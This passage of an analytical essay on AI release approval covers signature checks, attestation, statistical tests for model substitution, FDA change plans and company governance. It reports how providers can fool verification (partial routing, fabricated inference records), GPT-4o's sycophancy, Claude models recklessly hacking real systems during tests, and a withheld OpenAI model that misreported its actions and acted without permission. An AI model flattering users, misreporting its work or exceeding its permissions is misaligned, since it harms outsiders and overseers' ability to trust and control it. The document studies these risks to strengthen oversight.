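*CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris Kogias and colleagues, 2017) gives outsiders more to check. Witness servers check whether each update follows the project's release policy, and other servers rebuild the program from its source code and compare the results. Rebuilding would probably have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the hackers changed the program during the build and left the stored source code clean. Rebuilding can delay an update, so *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) proposes that monitors do it after release.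 The choice between rebuilding before and after release resembles the one between positive approval and an audit.

Rebuilding works poorly for large models. Retraining a frontier model would cost about as much as training it the first time, and small differences in the calculations would normally produce different weights. An approver can confirm that the released weights are the ones it tested, but it usually cannot confirm that they came from the training data and code that the developer describes.

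### Who controls the check?

The two-key design works only if the server checks both signatures. A developer that owns the server and writes its software can remove the check, or set up another server without one, however well the approver's key is protected. The signature would then not stop an unapproved model from running, but it would still be useful as evidence, because an investigator who found an unsigned model in use would know that the developer had skipped the approval.

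A signature is binding only if someone other than the developer controls the signature check. Apple controls the check for OpenAI's Mac apps. OpenAI cannot change what a customer's Mac will accept, although the customer can override the block. Apple has no such control over the models those apps reach through the internet, which run on servers elsewhere.

A cloud provider could do the same for a company that rents its servers. The sepsis company's provider, for example, could refuse to start any model without both signatures and let only the approver change that rule. This arrangement is less convincing for frontier models, because some cloud providers have invested billions in the developers they serve and some developers run their own data centres.

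Customers can enforce the rule through remote attestation, in which a chip proves to a distant computer what software its server is running. The manufacturer puts a private key inside the chip. When the server starts, the chip records the hashes of the software and the model as they load. A hospital's computer then sends the server a random number, and the chip signs the number and the hashes with that key. The random number prevents the server from reusing an old answer. The hospital sends its patient records only if the hashes match the version that the approver signed.

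*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) rates this kind of hardware as the strongest protection against a provider secretly substituting another model. The hardware also requires open-source serving software and a way to publish or verify model hashes, which many developers do not offer. The hospital has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a developer with physical access to the chip could try to attack it. The check protects only customers who insist on it, so a developer could still run an unapproved model for its own staff on an ordinary server without any hospital noticing.

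### Checking a model by its answers

Without special hardware, an outsider can try to recognise a model from its output. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes doing this with many one-token answers to trivial questions (a token is a word or part of a word), which requires no access to the weights. Model substitution is a problem even when nobody is trying to avoid an approver, because providers can save money by running smaller or less precise models. The paper cites a test by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the original weights.

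A checker who has the approved weights can do much better. A language model picks each token partly at random, based on a starting number called a seed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test providers. If the provider and the checker use the same seed, the checker can run the approved model on the same text and check whether it picks the same tokens. Honest providers matched the checker on more than 98% of tokens, and the rest differed because computers round numbers differently.

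The researchers used this method to detect providers that had reduced the weights from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, a common way to save money. With 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words, it scored above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory less precisely, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one of the three models, the standard test could not reliably detect a small change in the randomness setting when the checker and provider used different hardware, but a variant that gave more weight to rare large differences could.

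Karvonen and colleagues measured these results with the false alarm rate limited to 1%. At that rate, a regulator who tests an honest provider every day should expect three or four false alarms a year, so the regulator would need to repeat a failed test before accusing anyone.

It is less clear how well the method would detect a retrained model. The experiments covered reduced precision, wrong settings and simulated faults, which affect answers of every kind. A new version of the sepsis model might differ from the old one mainly on dialysis patients, so a checker who sampled few of their records could easily miss the change. A dishonest provider can also send only some requests to an unapproved model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that this greatly weakens statistical tests, and concluded that no software method works reliably against a provider determined to cheat. The checker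 should therefore sample answers that real customers received rather than send test questions that the provider might recognise.

Providers could supply more evidence by sending a compressed record of the model's internal calculations. With such a record, Karvonen and colleagues needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. But *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a provider could write any text it liked, run the approved model over it afterwards, and submit a matching record. The record therefore doesn't show that the approved model wrote the text.

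In principle, a provider could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran the approved model correctly without revealing the weights. At present, such proofs take far too long to produce. By one estimate that Karvonen and colleagues cite, proving a single 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model would take about 18 days, plus 23 days of preparation.

### Once the weights are public

None of these controls works once a model's weights are published. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them on a computer that does not check signatures, retrain them, remove the safety filter or write a new system prompt. The copies will still work even if the approver withdraws its signature.

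Even well-meaning companies run the same published model differently. Karvonen and colleagues report that after Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2, some other companies' versions matched Moonshot's own only 61% to 72% of the time on a rough measure of how the model used outside tools. An approver who had tested Moonshot's version would have learned less than it thought about what those companies' customers were using.

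A signature still helps people who want the approved version, since they can check that nobody altered it before it reached them. A hospital could refuse to install any other version. But a signature cannot stop someone who wants to run a dangerous version. Encrypting the weights so that only approved chips can unlock them would give the approver some control over customers' machines. However, the developer would then no longer be publishing the weights in the usual sense, and would still have its own unencrypted copy.

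For downloadable models, the approver has to consent before publication, and the signature check belongs on any system that can copy the weights out of the developer's network. The approver also has to test the model without its filters and after hostile retraining, because some users will run it that way.

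## Which updates and internal uses need a new approval?

Developers keep changing a model after an approver has tested it. They may retrain it on newer records, rewrite its system prompt, loosen a safety filter or connect it to new tools. A signed manifest can reveal such changes, but someone still has to decide which of them need a new approval. If every edit needs one, the approver will soon be approving edits without checking them. If only major updates need one, it matters who decides what counts as major, because even a small edit can change the model's behaviour in every conversation.

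### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains in unusual detail how the update came to be released.

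OpenAI's update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal (a score that training uses to make some answers more likely than others) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

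The standard tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small number of users and compares the results. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test in the release process measured it, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the new version.

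The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A separate approver who saw only the test results would probably have approved the update too. The testers' unease was the only useful warning, and OpenAI weighed it against evidence that customers were happy. An approver with nothing to gain from happy customers might have held the update for a week while someone wrote a test for what was bothering the testers. Such a test was feasible, since OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process after withdrawing the update.

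OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when its metrics look good. It planned an extra trial phase with volunteers and said it would publish the known limitations of minor updates. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI still decides whether to launch.

OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance. A law that required approval only for updates the developer considers important could easily have failed to cover it. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". That is a good warning, but an approver with limited hours would struggle to apply it as a rule.

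### A file outside the certificate

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's product includes a driver, a program that runs in the core of the operating system, where a fault can stop the whole machine. Microsoft had certified the driver, but CrowdStrike also frequently sends it content files that tell it which behaviour to look for, and these did not go through that certification. The trade magazine Intelligent Tech Channels describes their contents as configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver".

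CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the new file made the driver look up a twenty-first value in a list of only twenty, so the driver read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. Earlier files had not used the twenty-first value, so the flaw in the certified driver had caused no harm. CrowdStrike's own checking program passed the file because it was also designed for twenty-one values. SecurityWeek lists a missing test among the causes.

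The company quickly replaced the bad file, time-stamped 04:09 UTC, with a good one time-stamped 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts*. But a computer that keeps crashing cannot easily download a correction, and it took until about 29 July for 99% of the machines to come back. An approver should not assume that a release is harmless just because the developer can reverse it in an hour.

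The certificate covered the program but not the data that determined what the program did. Someone approving an AI system would make the same mistake by approving the weights and ignoring the system prompt because it is "only text". A change should need a new approval if it can alter the system's behaviour, whatever type of file it is in.

Certifying every content file would also have delayed CrowdStrike's responses to new attacks. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) instead describes more testing and a staged release, with extra deployment layers and acceptance checks. Staged releases are good at catching crashes because the first few machines fail within minutes. They would be much less useful for the sepsis model. A single hospital may see only a handful of dialysis patients with sepsis in a month, so a trial there would not reveal a rise in missed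 cases from 8% to 14%. OpenAI's A/B test was also a staged release, and its results were misleading because the participants enjoyed the flattery.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get future changes authorised in advance. A manufacturer applying to sell an AI device may include a "predetermined change control plan" describing the changes. If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. FDA accepts a plan only through procedures in which it makes an affirmative decision.

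FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, explains the three parts of a plan. A description of modifications lists each change the manufacturer intends to make. A modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and install the update, and sets the results the new version must achieve. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. OpenAI's experience suggests that the combined assessment matters, because changes that each looked good may have done damage together.

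FDA's example is a device that highlights possible cancers in images. The device's plan allows retraining to make detection faster if accuracy stays above a set level. The manufacturer retrains the model, finds it 20% faster and equally accurate, records the result and releases the update. Later, the manufacturer wants to use the device with a different dose of the imaging drug. The plan doesn't mention doses, and the change could affect safety, so the manufacturer has to apply again. It would also have had to apply again to release the faster model if that model had failed the accuracy test. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that most changes to the plan itself also need a new application.

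Changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. FDA also recommends that the plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so a general promise to improve the model as the manufacturer learns more would not qualify.

The plan has to specify what each new version is compared with. Suppose the sepsis company may release any version whose miss rate for dialysis cases is at most one percentage point higher than the previous version's. That rate could rise from 8% to 14% in six updates without breaking the rule. FDA's impact assessment avoids this by comparing each modified version with the device before any modifications.

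At least one company has used a plan for a substantial update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes a new version of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The new version had to meet the same overall accuracy targets as the original, on patients whose records were not used in the retraining. It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients, the kind of condition that would have forced the sepsis team to take the dialysis results seriously.

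Few manufacturers have adopted predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found them for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. The two teams evidently counted differently, but both found that most devices had no plan.

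Nobody has established why so few AI-enabled devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, quotes Dabek's team as citing "unidentified barriers". One possible reason is that a plan can cover only changes that the company foresees when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says that foreseeing them is often impossible for innovative AI devices. Many companies may also have little use for a plan because they rarely change their models. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI, says that manufacturers generally lock a model once it is on the market.

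The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defines in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

A plan would be harder to write for a frontier model. FDA can say whether a change stays within a device's intended use, but people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. A plan could still allow narrow changes, such as a new safety filter that blocks at least as many dangerous requests as the old one on a test the approver holds. It could hardly cover a new round of training like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

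### How carmakers sort their own updates

Under United Nations Regulation 156, the manufacturer has a larger role in deciding which updates need a new approval. In countries that apply the regulation, a government authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The manufacturer must also hold a time-limited certificate showing that it has a proper system for managing software updates. The manufacturer then assesses each update itself.

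*UN Regulation No 156* (2021), published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), lists what a manufacturer should consider when an update might add or alter functions: whether the documents behind the original approval would have to change, whether the old test results would no longer cover the vehicle, and whether a changed function would affect the approval. If the update does affect the approval, the manufacturer may need the approval authority to extend it before releasing the update.

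The manufacturer must keep a record of every update, including its purpose, the systems it might affect, whether the manufacturer sought approval, and confirmation that it passed its tests. Approved software also has an identification number, which the software company itemis describes as tied to the configuration that matters for approval. An inspector can therefore find out later what the manufacturer decided and why. The UN (2021) definition of an update includes changes to configuration parameters, so a carmaker could not leave out something like CrowdStrike's content file by arguing that it was not code.

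Letting manufacturers decide whether an update needs a new approval is a weakness because they save time and money by deciding it doesn't. An AI company could be tempted to call a new ability an improvement to an old one, as Boeing's staff did with MCAS.

If the need for a new approval depends on whether the old test results still apply, developers have less room to avoid one through creative wording. Retraining the sepsis model always makes its test results out of date, and even a short edit to the system prompt usually does, but changing the alert's colour does not.

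### Taking back part of a permission

Even a good sorting rule will let some bad changes through, and some dangers appear only in use. A regulator can respond by narrowing a permission it has already given. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) did this to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, on 11 November 2026.

The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways until the company shows that it has taken effective corrective action. In the week before the order, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* quotes the DMV's finding that driverless freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order changed Waymo's permits to test driverless cars and to carry passengers, according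 to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so the company can't continue its driverless freeway trips by calling them tests.

Waymo told Newsweek that the construction-site incidents involved no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also paused freeway rides in its other markets, where the order did not apply. This was the second such pause of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

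The order let the cars keep driving in cities, where the DMV had not found the same hazard. If the agency's only choices had been to withdraw the whole permit or leave it alone, it might well have waited until someone got hurt. The order also moved the burden of proof to Waymo. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective actions, so the DMV had reason to want more than another assurance.

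If the sepsis model turns out to work poorly for dialysis patients, the medical safety officer could likewise withdraw approval for them alone, and the hospitals would go back to checking those patients by hand. For a frontier model on the developer's own servers, an approver might suspend one tool, or restrict help with hacking to vetted security researchers. Partial withdrawal doesn't work for published weights. It also depends on somebody noticing the harm, which is harder when a patient who was already ill dies of an infection than when a taxi drives into roadworks.

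### Four routes for the sepsis model

The sepsis company could combine these methods in a rule with four routes. The time limits are only suggestions.

| Route | What it covers | What the medical safety officer does | When the change may go live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | Changes that cannot affect which patients trigger an alert, such as the colour of the screen | Reads the record and re-tests a random sample | At once |
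| Approve quickly | Retraining that fits an agreed change control plan | Runs a fixed test on records the team has never seen | After the officer signs, normally within two working days |
| Approve fully | New kinds of data, new groups of patients, new powers such as ordering antibiotics, and anything not listed elsewhere | Designs new tests and questions the team | When the officer is satisfied |
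| Emergency fix | A narrow repair for a fault that is endangering patients now | A deputy on call agrees, and the officer reviews the fix afterwards | Within the hour |

Full approval should be the default, so that a change nobody anticipated gets the most attention. The team may propose a cheaper route, but a mechanical test can check the proposal. Before each change under the notify route, a program runs the old and new versions on 10,000 stored patient records and compares the alerts. If even one differs, the change needs approval. If none does, the company can be 95% confident that the change affects fewer than about 3 in 10,000 patients like those in the records. (The test is harder to apply to a chatbot, whose answers vary from one attempt to the next.)

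The retrained version that the team released on Friday would have gone through the quick route. If the plan used the limit of 30 missed cases in 300, that version would very probably have failed. A version that fails should need full approval. Otherwise the team could keep making small adjustments and resubmitting until a bad version passed by chance. A one-in-forty chance of passing rises to about 22% over ten independent attempts.

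Restoring a version the officer has already approved should not need an emergency procedure. Nor should switching off a faulty feature, if the hospitals have another way to watch their patients. But sometimes neither will help. Suppose a hospital's laboratory starts reporting lactate, a substance that rises in sepsis, in different units, so that every value looks nine times lower. The model stops alerting nurses to many very sick patients, and older versions would make the same mistake. An engineer writes a line of code to convert the units, tests it on the previous day's records, and phones the deputy.

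The deputy should allow the fix only at that hospital and only for three days. If the officer hasn't approved it by then, the hospital goes back to manual checks. An expiry date is useful because reviews are easy to postpone once the crisis is over. The company should also count its emergencies. CrowdStrike's content files were urgent by nature and went out so often that the fast route was the normal one. If the sepsis team declares an emergency every month, the officer should ask why.

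OpenAI's late-night change to its system prompt was an emergency fix of this kind. It was reasonable because the new version was already reaching a huge number of people and restoring the old one took a day. But a prompt edit can have its own side effects, so a quick fix should still get a review even when it seems to have worked.

A model can also get worse without being edited, because patients change and hospitals buy new equipment. *AEGIS* warns that FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline, because a decline is not a reportable event. The officer's approval should therefore lapse after a year unless the model passes the test again on recent records. If the company builds its product on another firm's model, it should insist on a fixed version. Otherwise, the other firm's updates will reach the hospitals without passing through any of the four routes.

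### Does approval at release come too late?

All these rules start to apply when a model has users outside the company. That is early enough for the sepsis model, because the team can test a new version on live records without harming patients by hiding its alerts from nurses. But frontier models can do harm before release, because developers give them tools and computers to use during tests and in the company's own projects.

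Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

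A release approver could not have prevented these incidents, because the testing caused the harm. The victims were outsiders who had not agreed to take part, so the argument that developers impose risks on others also applies here.

Ordinary internal use is also a concern, because a model may work inside the company for months before the developer asks for permission to release it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, argues that companies will first use their most advanced systems internally, possibly for AI research. A model that writes code for its successor could introduce flaws that the successor's approver never finds. It may also have access to the company's secrets, perhaps including its own weights.

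Requiring approval before any internal use would be circular, because an approver needs test results to judge a model, and somebody has to run the model to get them. Developers also save many intermediate versions during training, and requiring approval for each one would stop research, including safety research. And many internal uses, such as asking an unreleased model to summarise a meeting, are harmless.

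Drug regulation faces the same circularity, because nobody can show that a medicine works without giving it to people. FDA reviews the planned conditions of a trial in the thirty days before it may begin, since the evidence about the drug doesn't exist yet. An AI rule could likewise require approval for the conditions in which a model runs instead of for each version. A developer might need approval before it lets a new model reach the internet in a hacking test, change the code that trains other models, or act for long periods without a person checking its work. The same approval could cover later versions as long as the safeguards stayed the same and the models had not become much more capable.

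Some checks on the hacking tests could be very simple. Before a test begins, a second engineer could try to open a public website from inside the test environment. If the page loads, the test doesn't start. Two-person integrity suits this job because the second person needs no special understanding of the model. Such a check might have exposed the misconfiguration that Anthropic described, but it would not have shown that the models would ignore signs that they were attacking real systems.

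Deciding whether a model may change the training code is much harder, and an outside approver has disadvantages in doing so. It would need to know the company's workings in detail, and it would learn secrets that rivals and foreign governments want. It would also struggle to enforce a refusal, because the developer controls the machines and there is no customer to insist on the approver's signature. An internal officer with protected status could make these decisions faster. An outside body could then inspect the records and have the power to suspend a particular kind of internal use, as the DMV did with freeways. That would be weaker than requiring outside approval beforehand, and it would rely on the developer to keep honest records of what its models were allowed to do.

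## Who can stop a release inside AI companies today?

The large AI developers already have people and committees with some say over releases, but few of these people and committees have the protections an independent approver would need. The companies' written procedures show, with some gaps, who recommends a release, who makes the decision and who can overrule it.

### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

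At OpenAI, a group of staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews models that might be able to cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, sets out the procedure.

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that may be much better at hacking than its last one. Staff first decide what test score would be a warning sign, then run automated tests. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, because a determined attacker might get around the refusals. The results go to the advisory group in a Capabilities Report. The group can then decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, or ask for a deeper study, for example by outside experts.

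A model that has crossed the threshold OpenAI calls "High" needs safeguards before release. Staff write a Safeguards Report that describes the safeguards, how well they work, and how much risk remains. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions. It tries to keep its requests as targeted and undisruptive as possible.

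The advisory group cannot refuse a release. All its recommendations go to OpenAI's leadership for a final decision, and an appendix to the framework defines leadership as the chief executive or someone he designates. Leadership may also decide without the group, so the group cannot block a release by withholding its advice.

The procedure covers only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The GPT-4o update that flattered its users would probably not have triggered it, since flattery is not one of these dangers. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are reasonable, but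 OpenAI itself decides whether they are met, and it has a competitive reason to decide that they are.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements, adds a firmer rule that bars OpenAI from deploying a model without further safeguards if its remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI also documents why it considers a risk acceptable. The company still decides what counts as acceptable, so the rule constrains the release decision but leaves it with OpenAI.

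The people who supply the evidence matter as much as the rules, and OpenAI has been reorganising them. In August 2026 it dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). OpenAI may still run as many tests, but if the testers now report to managers with launch dates to meet, the advisory group will get its evidence from people with more reason to be optimistic.

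In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached "Critical", the level above High. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI was preparing a new version. About two weeks later, the company released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI says it significantly strengthened its protections for the launch.

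### The board committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can stop a release the chief executive has approved. ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"* reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the committee's leaders when the company set it up in May 2024. He would have been overseeing his own decisions. That September, OpenAI made the committee independent, without Altman. Peters, in The Verge, listed its members as Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs it, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

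The committee's power gained some outside backing in October 2025, when OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a stated mission as well as profit. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have opposed the change, but they let it proceed on conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, counts 20 concessions. The most important, in its view, requires the new company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not profit, in safety and security decisions.

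The terms agreed with Delaware keep the committee within the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release that the company's own rules would allow. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, although he may observe the company's meetings. The other Foundation directors are less separate from the company, because all of them sat on both boards at the time of the conversion.

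OpenAI's committee can veto a release, and the state officials who negotiated this power could object if OpenAI abolished it. But a release does not need the committee's consent, so a model goes out if the members hear about a problem too late or cannot agree what to do about it. The members also don't choose the tests. Peters reported that the company's leadership would brief them on the safety evaluations of major releases.

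### Has a committee ever stopped a release?

No board committee at a major AI developer is publicly known to have stopped a release. Kolter told the Associated Press in late 2025 that his committee could ask for delays until the company had put safeguards in place. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, citing confidentiality, so the committee may have stopped or delayed a model without the public knowing.

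OpenAI has publicly held back at least one model. On 28 September 2026 it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the company had aimed to launch the model in October, and that the model did worse than its predecessor in two ways in internal tests. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

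This is good evidence that a developer can stop its own release even at some disadvantage to itself. The concerns came from its own researchers, who knew the model better than any outsider. But neither account mentions the board committee or explains who made the final decision. The timing was also unusual, because OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its AI agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and technology executives were to meet President Trump the next day. A company under that much scrutiny has a commercial reason to be careful, which it may not have when scrutiny is lower.

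Other reports from the same period are less encouraging. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September even though it was harder to monitor than earlier models and some employees were "deeply concerned". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems.

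In October OpenAI fired three employees. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, quote one who believes they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. This is one side of a dispute, but OpenAI's procedure relies on employees to raise concerns, and they will be less willing to do so if they think they could be fired for it.

### Anthropic's two signatures

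Anthropic's procedure requires approval from a named person. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff write reports on what a model can do and how well the safeguards work. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final judgement. The officer's duties include approving decisions to train or deploy a model based on these reports, interpreting the policy, and telling the board about serious breaches of it.

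This resembles the medical safety officer at the sepsis company, but Anthropic does not separate the officer from the people who build its models. In October 2024 it gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He could understand the evidence, which many outside approvers could not, but he owned part of the company and helped lead the research that produced the models. The two signers read the same internal reports, so their mistakes are likely to be correlated.

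The Long-Term Benefit Trust sits above Anthropic's board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust can choose and remove directors, eventually a majority of them, and the directors can replace the chief executive. The Trust does not approve releases, and using its power over the board would be far too slow to stop one that is days away, though it could change how the company behaves over a year or two. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

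Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind, and began publishing regular risk reports on its models. In some circumstances, outside experts must review a report with few or no redactions and publish their opinion of Anthropic's reasoning. This is better than an unchecked safety case, since a reviewer can point out that the company has explained away an awkward result. But Anthropic selects the reviewers, and they cannot delay the model's release. The rewrite also gave the two signers more discretion, because they no longer had to apply a fixed rule about when to stop.

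### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind also requires internal approval for its most dangerous models. Its Frontier Safety Framework lists "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. If a model reaches one, staff must write a safety case, and a corporate governance body must judge that case adequate before general release. The February 2025 version named three councils that might review the company's plans, two in DeepMind and one in Google. DeepMind's chief operating officer has co-chaired one of them. These councils can include people who did not build the model, but they work for the company that will sell it.

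Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 gives the release decision to "a leadership team". The research or product team and other reviewers assess the remaining risk. The leaders then ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. Meta has published the weights of many of its models, so approval could be final, whereas a hosted service can be withdrawn. The framework does not require the leadership team to include anyone whose job is independent of the launch.

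xAI, which developed the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX, had the least specific rules. Its risk management framework of August 2025 assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers and sets numerical limits on some tests, such as how often a model may answer forbidden questions about weapons. The limits are useful because an outsider could check them. But the framework does not identify anyone whose consent a release needs.

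The companies revise these rules often, so the table gives the date of each.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or his delegate | The board, and its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release | Framework of April 2025, state agreements of October 2025 |
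| Anthropic | Staff who write the capability and safeguard reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, most of which the Trust can choose | Policy of May 2025, rewritten in February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | An internal governance body | No special procedure | Frameworks of February and September 2025 |
| Meta | Research or product team and other reviewers | A leadership team | No special procedure | Framework of February 2025 |
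| xAI | Risk owners | Not specified | Not specified | Framework of August 2025 |

None of the five companies gives release authority to anyone outside the company. The internal approvers with the strongest formal power are also the least independent. Anthropic's officer can prevent a release by declining to sign, but he is a senior executive. OpenAI's committee is more independent, but a release goes ahead unless it intervenes.

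OpenAI could combine the two advantages fairly easily by requiring the committee's written consent for any model at the High or Critical level. The committee would then need its own technical staff, and a launch might sometimes wait for a meeting. Both seem acceptable for a handful of releases a year. Decisions on routine updates would be better left with the company's safety staff, since four part-time directors could not review them properly.

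### The safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared

The closest precedent for shared release authority in AI is the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft. Microsoft was building OpenAI's models into its own products, including the search engine Bing, so either company could put a dangerous model into use. The two companies told the British government in 2023 that the board approved decisions by either of them to deploy models above a certain capability level, such as GPT-4. On paper, this meant that neither company could deploy such a model without the board's approval.

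The safety board failed early on, when Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. The test became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to The New York Times. He said the board had learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and had then done nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though it approved them afterwards.

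OpenAI's directors also learned of the missed approval by accident. According to the journalist Keach Hagey's account of the company, neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, mentioned it during a six-hour board meeting. An employee told one of the directors about it in the hallway on the way out. Hagey also reports that Altman had told the directors that the safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one.

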